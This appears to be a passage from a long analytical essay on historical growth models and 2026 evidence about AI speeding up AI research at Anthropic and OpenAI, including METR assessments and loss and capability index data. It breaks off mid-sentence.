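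Roodman does not believe in infinite output, which would break the laws of physics. The forecast also does not fit the steadiness of recent growth, since American output per person has risen by about 1.7 per cent a year since 1820. He suggests that the world economy is less stable than those two centuries make it look, and could either surge, most plausibly because of AI, or collapse. He argues that standard growth models produce steady growth only if economists assume it, while acceleration follows naturally once technology, people and capital all feed back into one another. That can happen even if ideas are getting harder to find. But the tiny probability of 10^−69 depends on the equation's assumption that the same law holds throughout. The equation does not allow for a surprise comparable to couples choosing to have two children, which von Foerster's equation left out.

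### Hanson's growth modes

History might consist of a few long periods of steady growth, each much faster than the last, rather than one accelerating curve. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) fits world output over two million years to three exponentials, with smooth or sharp changes between them. It also includes the earlier growth of animal brains for comparison.

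| What grew | Doubling time | When it began to dominate |
|---|---|---|
| Brain size | 34 million years | 550 million BC |
| Hunting economy | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming economy | 909 years | About 4900 BC |
| Industrial economy | 6.3 years | 2020 |

Each mode is about 150 to 240 times as fast as the one before. If the next change were as large, the world economy would start doubling every one to two weeks, probably within the next century. Hanson admits this sounds fantastic, but notes that a forecast of the industrial economy would have sounded just as fantastic to a farmer.

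Hanson's most interesting evidence for the informational account is the number of scientific journals, which has doubled about every 15 years since about 1750. The world economy was then doubling about once a century, but by the late twentieth century it too was doubling every 15 years. On this reading, a network of specialists who publish for one another provided a new way of spreading knowledge, which grew inside the old economy until it determined how fast the whole economy grew. Hanson calls the support for this weak. The number of "important" discoveries doubled only every 20 years, so over 60 years the number of journals multiplied by 16 and the number of discoveries by eight.

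Hanson's curve misses the data by 1.7 per cent on average, compared with 10 per cent for the best hyperbola, which reaches infinity in 2004. This comparison flatters his curve, because it has eight adjustable numbers and the hyperbola has at most three. His forecast of the next mode also depends on only three earlier jumps, and one of those is from brain size to economic output, which are different quantities.

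The early data are also very sparse. Hanson had only two population estimates for the almost two million years before 10,000 BC. Genetic evidence suggests about ten thousand people at the start, and a separate estimate from 1984 gives about half a million at some point between 1 million and 500,000 BC. Nobody measured ancient output directly, so the economic historian Brad DeLong calculated it from population, assuming that income per person depended on how fast the population was growing. The output figures therefore largely restate the population figures, and the two can't serve as separate evidence for the same acceleration.

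Recent data allow a better test, and they show that the industrial mode, at least as Hanson estimated it, has not fully arrived. His curve implies that in 2020, the midpoint of the change to that mode, output should have been doubling about every 12.5 years. By Roodman's figures, the last doubling took 19 years, from 2000 to 2019.

### A singularity that ended in 1918

In *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone*, Shalizi (2010) claims that the singularity has already happened, that "we call it 'the industrial revolution'", and that it was over by the end of 1918. He finds everything science-fiction writers expect of a singularity in the nineteenth century. Technology grew exponentially and unpredictably. Railways and telegraphs overcame old limits of distance and time, and people's lives became bound up with machines. Markets and bureaucracies emerged as vast, inhuman systems for processing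 information, and they kept expanding.

Shalizi calls this a "semi-crank pet notion", but it is a good argument against one meaning of "singularity". If the word means technological change so fast that nobody can see past it, which is Chalmers's loose sense, the industrial revolution qualifies. The industrial revolution is a much worse fit for an *intelligence* explosion, since Shalizi himself describes the markets and bureaucracies as "not even intelligent, as we experience intelligence".

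The end date is also hard to defend. World output grew 37-fold in the twentieth century, and most of that growth came after 1918. DeLong takes up the claim in *As Cosma Shalizi says the singularity* and divides the period since 1750 into a century that opened up the possibilities, to 1870, and a longer one that set the pattern, to 2010. Shalizi has since moved closer to this view. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as social technology*, he and Henry Farrell write that the Singularity began two centuries ago and that AI is "another stage in the Long Industrial Revolution", which would mean that the Singularity did not end in 1918.

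Farrell and Shalizi suggest what connects the stages. No one can keep track of a modern society, so people rely on simplified summaries, such as prices, census categories and election results, which Farrell and Shalizi call coarse-grainings. Language models produce such summaries from enormous bodies of text. This explains how a society could become better at solving problems while its members stayed the same. But Farrell and Shalizi stress that every summary leaves something out, and that models trained to do well on average do worse on rare or new situations. They offer no reason to expect that each improvement in the summaries would speed up the next.

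### Has civilisation been improving itself all along?

Magnus Vinding, who writes on philosophy and future technology, makes a related argument from the history of tools. In *Two contrasting models of intelligence and future growth*, he distinguishes the cognitive abilities of individuals from the general ability to achieve goals. Individuals' cognitive abilities have hardly changed in 20,000 years, and some people back then may have had brains 15 to 20 per cent larger than today's average. Vinding therefore credits tools and culture with the enormous increase in the ability to achieve goals. By 1500, people were already using the best tools of their day to make better ones, which he considers recursive self-improvement by the whole set of tools rather than by any one of them.

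Vinding concludes that machines could surpass people at every mental task without causing a growth explosion, because thinking is only one of many bottlenecks. In *When Machines Improve Machines*, he reduces the question of whether intelligence can explode to the question of whether the economy can.

The history of brains can't support that much, because individual ability hardly varied and so the record can't show what would happen if it rose. If a farmer's fields get the same rain every year, better ploughs may explain every increase in the harvest, but twice the rain could still make a difference. The only large differences in ability we can observe are between species, and they suggest that brains matter a great deal, since chimpanzees also live in groups and use tools but have not built an economy.

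François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the Keras programming library, reached a similar conclusion in 2017 in *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*. MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), written by Yudkowsky, quotes much of the essay. Chollet accepts most of the informational account. He argues that human intelligence is mainly in books, computers, mathematics and institutions rather than in brains, and that civilisation has long used these to improve itself. But he draws the opposite conclusion, because he thinks the result has been roughly linear progress. He judges that physics advanced about as much from 1950 to 2000 as from 1900 to 1950, and that mathematics was moving no faster than in 1920.

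*Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) reports a similar pattern in productivity. Its evidence across countries and periods suggests that productivity rises by a steady amount each year, rather than by the steady percentage that growth theory usually assumes. If productivity starts at 100 and gains 2 points a year, it grows by 2 per cent in the first year but by only 1 per cent once it reaches 200.

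The longer record is less favourable to Chollet. *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2023) found that the yearly gains became larger around 1650, 1830 and 1930. Progress was linear within each period, so the years since 1930 fit Chollet's view, but over the past four centuries it accelerated.

Yudkowsky rejects the claim that progress is linear, arguing that world output has grown nonlinearly on almost any timescale. He broadly agrees with Chollet about recent science, but blames bureaucracy, which he wouldn't expect to hold back a single unified AI. He also argues that feedback loops being familiar doesn't mean a new one will run at a familiar speed, and gives the nuclear weapon as an example of a very fast one.

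His best counterexample is Go. People built up their knowledge of the game over many centuries, and AlphaGo Zero surpassed it in three days. A single system can therefore do better at something than a civilisation that has worked on it for a long time. Go is an easy case, however, because a computer can play millions of games against itself and the winner is always clear, whereas most sciences need slow experiments.

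Mathematics is closer to Go in this respect, and Chollet's claim no longer holds there. The burst of AI proofs in 2026 was certainly not linear progress, though it does not prove that there is a loop.

### What the account has to exclude

Chollet and Agüera y Arcas agree that civilisation is a system that improves itself. Chollet sees no explosion in its history and Agüera y Arcas sees several, mainly because they define the word differently. If any change in how information travels counts, then human history is a long series of explosions, and saying that another is under way adds very little. Yudkowsky similarly complains that if "recursive self-improvement" means any process with a positive feedback loop, the world is full of it.

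Defenders of the account can answer by making it stricter. They could count only knowledge that improves what people or machines can do, and require that new knowledge speed up further discovery, so that the growth rate rises over several rounds. The growth in digital storage would then not qualify, because most of the added capacity was for copies. It would be unclear whether writing and printing qualify, because nobody can separate their effects from those of everything else that changed at the time.

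The growth of population and technology from the first farms to the 1960s would pass if the early estimates are roughly right. It had a feedback loop with a known mechanism, and its growth rate rose many times over. It was much slower than the growth in AI forecasts, with each doubling taking centuries for most of that time. It produced no mind more intelligent than a person, but it took civilisation from farming to landing on the moon.

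The stricter version also implies that this explosion stopped. From the 1970s to the early 2020s, neither world population nor world output grew at an increasing rate, even as digital networks spread to billions of people. An explosion that began with AI would therefore be either a new one or the old one restarted after half a century.

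## How much of AI research is now done by AI?

AI could restart the loop between knowledge and the number of thinkers only by doing research itself, especially research on AI. By late 2026, it wrote most of the code at leading laboratories and could run many experiments unaided, while people still chose the questions and decided which results to trust. Nobody knows exactly how much faster this makes research, because easy measures such as lines of code exaggerate the gain, and careful trials have become hard to run.

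### From the question to the result

Researchers choose a question, design an experiment, write the code, run the experiment and judge the result. AI has taken over more of the coding than of the other steps. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code added to the company's codebase in May 2026. The share was a few per cent before Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025.

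Agents also run experiments and repair them when they fail. In one case, a routine upgrade at Anthropic began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude a short prompt and access to the computers. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the debugging option that caused the crash, reproduced the fault and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours instead of the usual two or three days. Anthropic put Claude's success rate on its most open-ended tasks at 76 per cent in May, up 50 percentage points in six months, although another copy of Claude judged the results.

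OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had built an automated "research intern", by which it means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI next aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

OpenAI published a second report in November estimating how often coding agents finished a task without human help, which shows how much direction they still need. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the estimates.

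| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Both rates at least doubled in seven months, but about two thirds of the tasks that would take a person most of a working day still needed someone to step in. Success also depended on the kind of work, with agents succeeding 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent at writing the code that runs finished models for customers.

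Designing experiments used to be entirely human work. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of zero meant the strong model did no better than its weak supervisor, and 100 per cent meant it did as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23 per cent in about a week. The agents proposed and tested their own hypotheses, shared what they found, and reached 97 per cent.

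The agents had more time, working 800 hours in total, whereas two people working 40-hour weeks would have put in about 80. But the agents' computing cost only about $18,000. A more serious limitation is that people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, so the agents could always measure their progress. The method they found also didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

Anthropic has also tested judgement more directly. Its staff found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. They showed Claude models the work up to that point and asked what to do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, compared each answer with the researcher's choice. It rated the answer from the best model of November 2025 as better 51 per cent of the time, and the answer from Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, as better 64 per cent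 of the time.

In these cases, the researcher had taken a wrong turn. In 127 others, where the researcher had made a good choice, the models won only about 20 per cent of the time. If every decision were one of these two kinds, a model that won 64 per cent of the first and 20 per cent of the second would win more than half the time overall only if researchers took a wrong turn in more than two thirds of their decisions. The rise from 51 to 64 per cent is therefore stronger evidence that the models are improving than that they make better decisions than researchers.

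People still choose the questions and judge the final results. OpenAI says people set its priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. AI has started to help check the work. A Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change to Anthropic's code, and the company calculates that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. But finding a fault in a program is easier than deciding whether an experiment has shown anything important.

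### What lines of code measure

The share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of its share of the research. Compilers, which turn a programmer's text into instructions for a chip, have produced nearly all machine code for decades, but people kept programming by describing what they wanted at a higher level.

Output per engineer looks more informative. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since it measures quantity rather than quality. The figure is also hard to reconcile with the share of code that Claude writes. If up to 20 per cent of the code doesn't come from Claude, that part alone could be 1.6 times the entire output of 2024, yet some staff say they have stopped writing code altogether. Anthropic explains that its system fails to count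 some of Claude's lines, and that other programs generate some of the rest. Either way, a line of code doesn't represent the same amount of work in 2026 as it did in 2024.

Even a true eightfold gain in coding wouldn't make research eight times as fast. Suppose that coding takes up a share p of a project's time and that AI makes it s times as fast, while everything else takes as long as before. The whole project then speeds up by a factor of

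1 / (1 − p + p/s)

This is Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use to work out how much a faster component improves a whole machine.

| Share of time spent coding | Coding 2 times as fast | 8 times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.25 |
| 40% | 1.25 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| 60% | 1.4 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| 80% | 1.7 | 3.3 | 5 |

The last column shows the upper limit that the rest of the work places on the gain. Anthropic has already run into this problem, because its engineers can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it. The formula can also understate the gain, since it leaves out changes in which projects people do and how they do them. When code takes almost no effort to write, a researcher might test ten ideas instead of arguing about which one to test.

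OpenAI counts some things that are closer to research, such as the number of experiments per researcher. Fortune (2026) reported that this number reached its highest level in mid-August since tracking began in January 2025. But an agent can raise this number by running experiments that a careful person would have skipped.

OpenAI also reported 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday in its research organisation. Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day*, points out that this measures how long agents run rather than what they achieve. A workday here means eight hours, so one agent running around the clock for each researcher would give a ratio of three, whether or not its work was useful. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that some researchers use up to $23,000 worth of coding agents a day. This spending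 shows how much OpenAI expects from the agents, but it doesn't measure their results either.

### Asking the researchers

Another way to measure uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up someone's work, is to ask the people doing the work. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 members of its research teams. The median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI, on projects they would have worked on regardless. Anthropic considers the claim plausible but expects the true figure was somewhat lower.

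The answer is hard to reconcile with the eightfold increase in code. By the formula above, making coding eight times as fast speeds up the whole job fourfold only if coding used to take 86 per cent of the time. That is possible for a full-time programmer but unlikely for people who also read papers, attend meetings and wait for training runs, unless AI has sped up those activities as well.

Estimates may run high partly because AI makes it worthwhile to do jobs that nobody would otherwise have done. In April, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. But without Claude, Anthropic would hardly have paid someone to do this, so the fixes were worth less to the company than four years of an engineer's time. Anthropic tried to word its question to exclude such work, but its staff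 may not have followed the wording closely.

Anthropic got more modest answers when it asked 18 people whether Mythos Preview could replace an entry-level researcher after three months of work on the software around it. Four said yes. The two results can both be true, since a tool can greatly increase what people produce and still be unable to do the job without them.

Fourfold output per person would not mean fourfold progress either, since AI can't give every researcher four times as many chips for experiments. Ryan Greenblatt, whose estimate of a software explosion Davidson and Houlden used, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). That now looks too low. In the autumn, Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times for Claude Opus 5.5, and METR's *Independent Assessment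 of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* found evidence of a larger one, though Anthropic redacted most of that evidence. All of these estimates are far below four.

### When AI made programmers slower

The best reason to distrust self-reports comes from *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, a randomised trial that METR published in July 2025. Sixteen programmers listed 246 tasks on large software projects that they had worked on for years, and METR randomly chose whether they could use AI for each task. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20 per cent, but they took 19 per cent longer with AI.

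The result doesn't describe the agents of late 2026. The programmers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which needed frequent correction, on projects they knew better than any model could. The result still matters because people who had just finished the work were wrong about whether AI had saved them any time, which makes it hard to accept a fourfold estimate without other evidence.

METR began a larger trial later in 2025, and its early results suggested instead that AI saved time. Returning programmers needed about 18 per cent less time with AI, and new recruits about 4 per cent less, but the margins of error for both groups included zero. By February 2026 METR had decided to change the design because the programmers' behaviour was distorting the results. Some refused to take part if it meant working without AI for half their tasks. Others held back tasks, in METR's (2026) words, "specifically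 due to expecting that work to be accelerated by AI".

Suppose a programmer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the rest. Using AI throughout would save two and a half of the ten hours. If the programmer submits only the five tasks that AI doesn't speed up, the trial will find that AI has no effect, and this bias grows as AI becomes more useful because more of the tasks it helps with most are missing from the data.

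Timing individual tasks also underestimates the speedup when people work on several at once. Many programmers now start several agents and move between them. Someone who finishes three tasks in the same hour has worked three times as fast as someone who finishes one, but timing each task gives an hour in both cases. A trial could avoid these problems by assigning whole teams to work with or without AI for months and comparing what they achieve, but no leading laboratory is likely to make half of its researchers give up their agents for that long.

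### Competing on the same problem

A public contest called the NanoGPT speedrun gives a more direct comparison of people and AI. Competitors write programs that train a small language model to a set loss on unseen text using eight Nvidia H100 chips, and the fastest program wins. Each new record builds on the last. The work resembles pretraining research at an AI laboratory, and at least one idea from it, a training method called Muon, has been used to train much larger models.

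In April 2026, METR published a study of all 77 training-speed records set since May 2024. Together, the records cut training time from 45 minutes to 1.43, a 31-fold speed-up. Only four records credited an AI agent, each with a human partner. METR rated all four as shallow or moderate, meaning they adjusted settings or adapted known methods. One agent also noticed that the program had been ignoring one of its settings, a bug that people had missed for months.

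METR draws no firm conclusion from this, because most recent human records were no deeper. The sample of four is also very small, and the list omits failed attempts, so nobody can tell how much computing the agents used or how closely people guided them. A model may also have read about the best tricks during training.

In July, METR therefore ran the agents itself, starting from a recent record. To estimate the cost of human progress, it used figures from two prolific competitors, who suggested that each further improvement of 1 per cent takes about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 of a skilled person's time. METR then gave agents more than $10,000 each, including the cost of experiments, and looked for the budget at which people would have achieved as much as the agents, which it calls the expenditure horizon. Agents achieve more than people on budgets below this horizon and less on budgets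 above it.

The horizons ranged from zero to $3,000. The apparent gains from the older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, disappeared when METR retimed the final programs. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 found real improvements, but at $3,000 the best agents had gained only about 1.2 per cent, the same as a person would have, and beyond that they fell behind.

METR explains the pattern with a model of apple picking. An agent can reach only the lower branches, but it picks those apples faster and more cheaply than a person. Sending a second agent doesn't help much, because it looks for the same apples. There was a similar pattern in the results of RE-Bench, a set of research tasks that METR published in 2024. The best agents scored four times as high as human experts when both had two hours, but the experts scored twice as high as the agents when both had 32 hours.

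Anthropic gives each new Claude model some code that trains a small AI and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast. By April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

The difference probably lies in the starting code. Anthropic says that the size of the speed-up depends heavily on how much room for improvement the code leaves, and that it shouldn't be read as a speed-up in real training. In the speedrun, two years of competition had already removed most of the waste. An agent that can make ordinary code 52 times as fast might make code that experts have already optimised only 1 per cent faster. Laboratories have both kinds of code, but they have had strong reason to optimise the code for their largest training runs.

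Agents can get further with enough computing. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two weeks in which agents from OpenAI and Anthropic competed on a related track, which rewards reaching the target in the fewest training steps. They made about 10,000 attempts and used some 14,000 hours on Nvidia H200 chips. The best reached the target in 2,930 steps, 2 per cent fewer than the human record of 2,990. If an hour on one of these chips cost $3, the computing came to about $42,000. That isn't a fair price comparison with human research, because people also need computing for their experiments. But the amount of computing used suggests that the agents succeeded largely by trying a great many things.

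METR's experiment tested agents working alone. A person who used them to find the easy improvements and spent the saved time on harder ones might do better than either the person or the agents alone. The experiment also tested models that Anthropic and OpenAI had replaced by the autumn, and a speedrun covers only one small part of AI research.

### Benchmarks and ordinary work

Research benchmarks tend to favour AI because their tasks are self-contained and have answers that a program can check. Real tasks depend on knowing what colleagues have already tried or what the result is for. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on actual tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, not even the two with the highest scores on its capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into one number.

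In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) compared the length of task that benchmark trends imply an AI can complete four times out of five with what OpenAI and Google report from their own staff's work. The benchmark-based task lengths were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

This comparison probably exaggerates the gap. OpenAI counts only tasks that an agent finished without human help, so a task doesn't count if a researcher stepped in for a minute. Staff also choose the agents' tasks, and they may give harder ones to better agents. But even if Naam overstates the gap by a factor of five, an AI that can complete a week-long benchmark task would reliably complete only about a day of real research.

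### A better tool or a replacement?

People can accept all of these measurements and still disagree about whether AI research is heading towards full automation. In January 2026, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, reported on an expert workshop on automating AI research. One view is that laboratories are already moving towards full automation. Another is that AI is the latest in a long line of research tools, like compilers and the software libraries that already do most of the mathematics in machine learning.

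The argument for seeing AI as a tool is that earlier inventions also took over most of what programmers used to do. Each one made researchers faster, and progress came to depend on the work that remained. If that happens again, AI will bring one or more large gains, but progress will still depend on people who know what to look for.

Unlike a compiler, an AI model may get better at choosing what to work on. Anthropic says its employees first carry out specified tasks, then find their own way to a goal, and eventually decide which goals are worthwhile. It reports that Claude has moved through the first stage and well into the second. Mowshowitz cites the writer Benjamin Todd, who extrapolates from Anthropic's data that Claude will lead the company's research by the middle of 2027. This forecast assumes that Claude will master the third stage in the same way as the first two.

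Anthropic also argues that AI could greatly speed up progress without having great judgement. Ideas as important as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, come years apart. Most progress in between comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If choosing directions is 5 per cent of the work and AI does the rest instantly, Amdahl's law implies that the work could go 20 times faster, provided that people can direct 20 times as many projects and have the chips to run them.

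The speedrun supports part of this argument. Shallow and moderate improvements made training 21 times as fast, and deeper ones multiplied that by only about 1.5, for a total speed-up of 31 times. But many of the shallow improvements came from importing things other people had invented. One record cut the time substantially by switching to FlexAttention, a newly released library that was hard to build but easy to adopt. Imported ideas alone made training 6.7 times as fast. A contest can get its deep ideas from the rest of the field, but the field as a whole has no outside source for them, and the leading laboratories do much of the inventing.

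The two readings therefore differ most over whether AI will learn to judge what is worth doing. METR's latest evaluation of public models, published in November, included tasks meant to test this (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of them. In one, models designed new tests of AI, which is part of METR's own job, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The models continued to improve exponentially on coding tasks with clear answers.

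We would expect this contrast from reinforcement learning, because a research direction may take a year to prove good or bad. Laboratories might get around the delay by training models on records of past projects whose outcomes are known, much as Anthropic used finished sessions to test Claude's choice of next step. But these records contain far fewer examples than there are programs to write, and they show only what happened to the directions that people chose.

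## Are AI capabilities improving faster, and is AI the cause?

AI can write most of a laboratory's code without making its models improve any faster, for instance if every experiment still has to wait weeks for chips. Showing that improvement has sped up therefore takes separate evidence. By December 2026, there was good evidence that the pace had risen at Anthropic, probably to about twice the earlier rate, and OpenAI's pretraining had sped up sharply. Whether AI was the cause is much less certain, and outsiders can't examine most of the evidence that it was.

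### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The best outside evidence comes from METR, whose staff had access to Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR's staff saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and internal training metrics, and could ask researchers to explain them. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that they also reviewed training computation, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. They did not ask to try the unreleased models. METR relies on donations and accepts no payment for its work, although AI companies give it free use of their models (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

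METR controlled its own methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the report. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made the conclusions harder to check. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

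The main public measure is AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Such an index combines many benchmarks by a method that examiners use to compare pupils who sat different tests. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the formula for a mathematics index on the same scale. The probability that a model answers a question correctly is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

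where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A computer finds the values that best fit all the results at once. Epoch then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

METR dated each model by when most Anthropic employees could use it, which puts released and unreleased models on the same timeline. It found that AECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a LessWrong thread that re-analyses METR's graph, puts the new pace at about 29 points a year, which implies an old pace of about 15. A gain as large as the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 would take about 16 months at the old pace and about eight at the new one.

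Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. METR said it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

### How firm is the factor of two?

METR's main estimate has a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, but this accounts only for uncertainty in each model's score. When METR tried other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

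The range is wide because the index has no natural unit. If the questions that separate the best recent models are closer together in difficulty than the index scale implies, the recent gains are smaller than they look. More benchmark results of the same kind would not settle whether they are.

The estimate also depends on which models are included, falling to 1.4 when METR adds other developers' models. Anthropic also had a fairly slow period before late 2025, which makes its later pace look faster. The unreleased models are evidence that the pace really changed. Mowshowitz points out that the public models alone could be explained by a single jump when Claude Mythos Preview appeared in the spring, with no other change in pace. The newer unreleased models lie too high to fit that explanation, and adding them raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

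AI capabilities may have both jumped and begun improving faster. dprkay fitted the graph with a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a steeper line, and found a smaller change in slope than METR did.

| Analysis of Anthropic's models | New pace relative to the old |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 (1.5–2.8) |
| METR, other assumptions about difficulty | 1.1–2.9 |
| METR, with other developers' models | 1.4 |
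| dprkay, jump at Mythos Preview and a steeper line | 1.63 |
| dprkay, the same with a ten-week delay | 1.69 |

Every estimate in the table is above 1, so some acceleration is likely. But the factor of two depends as much on METR's wider judgement, which draws partly on evidence that Anthropic redacted, as on the public graph.

### Anthropic's own threshold

The factor of two has practical importance because Anthropic uses it in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing dangerous capabilities. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Anthropic meets it if two things are true:

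1. The company observes or expects overall progress in capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research.
2. The automation of research by AI is a plausible reason, rather than faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). Anthropic was less definite in the private version of the report. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate there was a factor just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but that it also called a factor above two "plausible". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the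 public than "less than two".

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR had been more critical of Anthropic's February report. In a May review, METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small staff survey with poorly framed questions. METR also found that the report overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before automating all of it.

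By early November, Anthropic was telling prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks the company has already crossed it. They disagree partly about how to count. METR tentatively estimates that AI causes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. If the pace has gone from 1 to 2, AI alone would have raised it to 1.8. That is just short of the threshold on a strict reading, which requires AI alone to double the pace. But the policy, as Cotra describes it, requires only a doubled pace that AI plausibly explains. Her reading fits that wording better, though the measurements are far too rough to distinguish 1.8 from 2.

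### The fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss

The evidence from OpenAI covers only pretraining, the first stage of training. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code that the company had kept out of training. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that progress in predicting text, which the loss measures, drives most other progress in AI, and that companies should use the loss to agree on safety limits.

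*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) gives losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. The loss uses natural logarithms (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*), so it can be converted into the probability that a model typically assigned to the fragment of code that came next. This probability rose from 37 per cent for GPT-3.5 to 40 per cent for GPT-4 and 47 per cent for the later model.

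*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the losses OpenAI published for 13 models, leaving out an internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026. Since February 2026 it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, which is 7.1 times as fast. The drop from 0.91 to 0.76 would have taken nearly seven years at the old rate but takes about one at the new rate. Ordinarily the curve should flatten, because each further reduction of the same size requires multiplying the computation by a larger factor.

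This does not mean that the capabilities of OpenAI's models are improving seven times as fast. On 4 December, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with Anthropic's loss curve, which also falls over time. Kaplan points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the measure leaves out reinforcement learning. Each company tests its models on its own code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of the two curves but not their levels. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists some of the models for which Anthropic compared loss with AECI.

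| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o3, AECI rose by 22 points while the loss hardly changed. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of this gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower on AECI. Anthropic's models follow the same pattern on a smaller scale: Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss, but their AECI scores were 130, 133 and 140.

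OpenAI's loss was therefore almost flat during a period when its models improved quickly. The steep fall in 2026 is good evidence that its pretraining got better, but it doesn't show how much faster its finished models are improving.

### One change of pace or a continuing acceleration?

A single increase in pace is different from one that keeps growing, and only the second fits the mathematics of an intelligence explosion. In April 2026, Epoch AI tested eight curves on four measures of capability. The simplest was a straight line, y = a + bt. The most extreme was a hyperbola,

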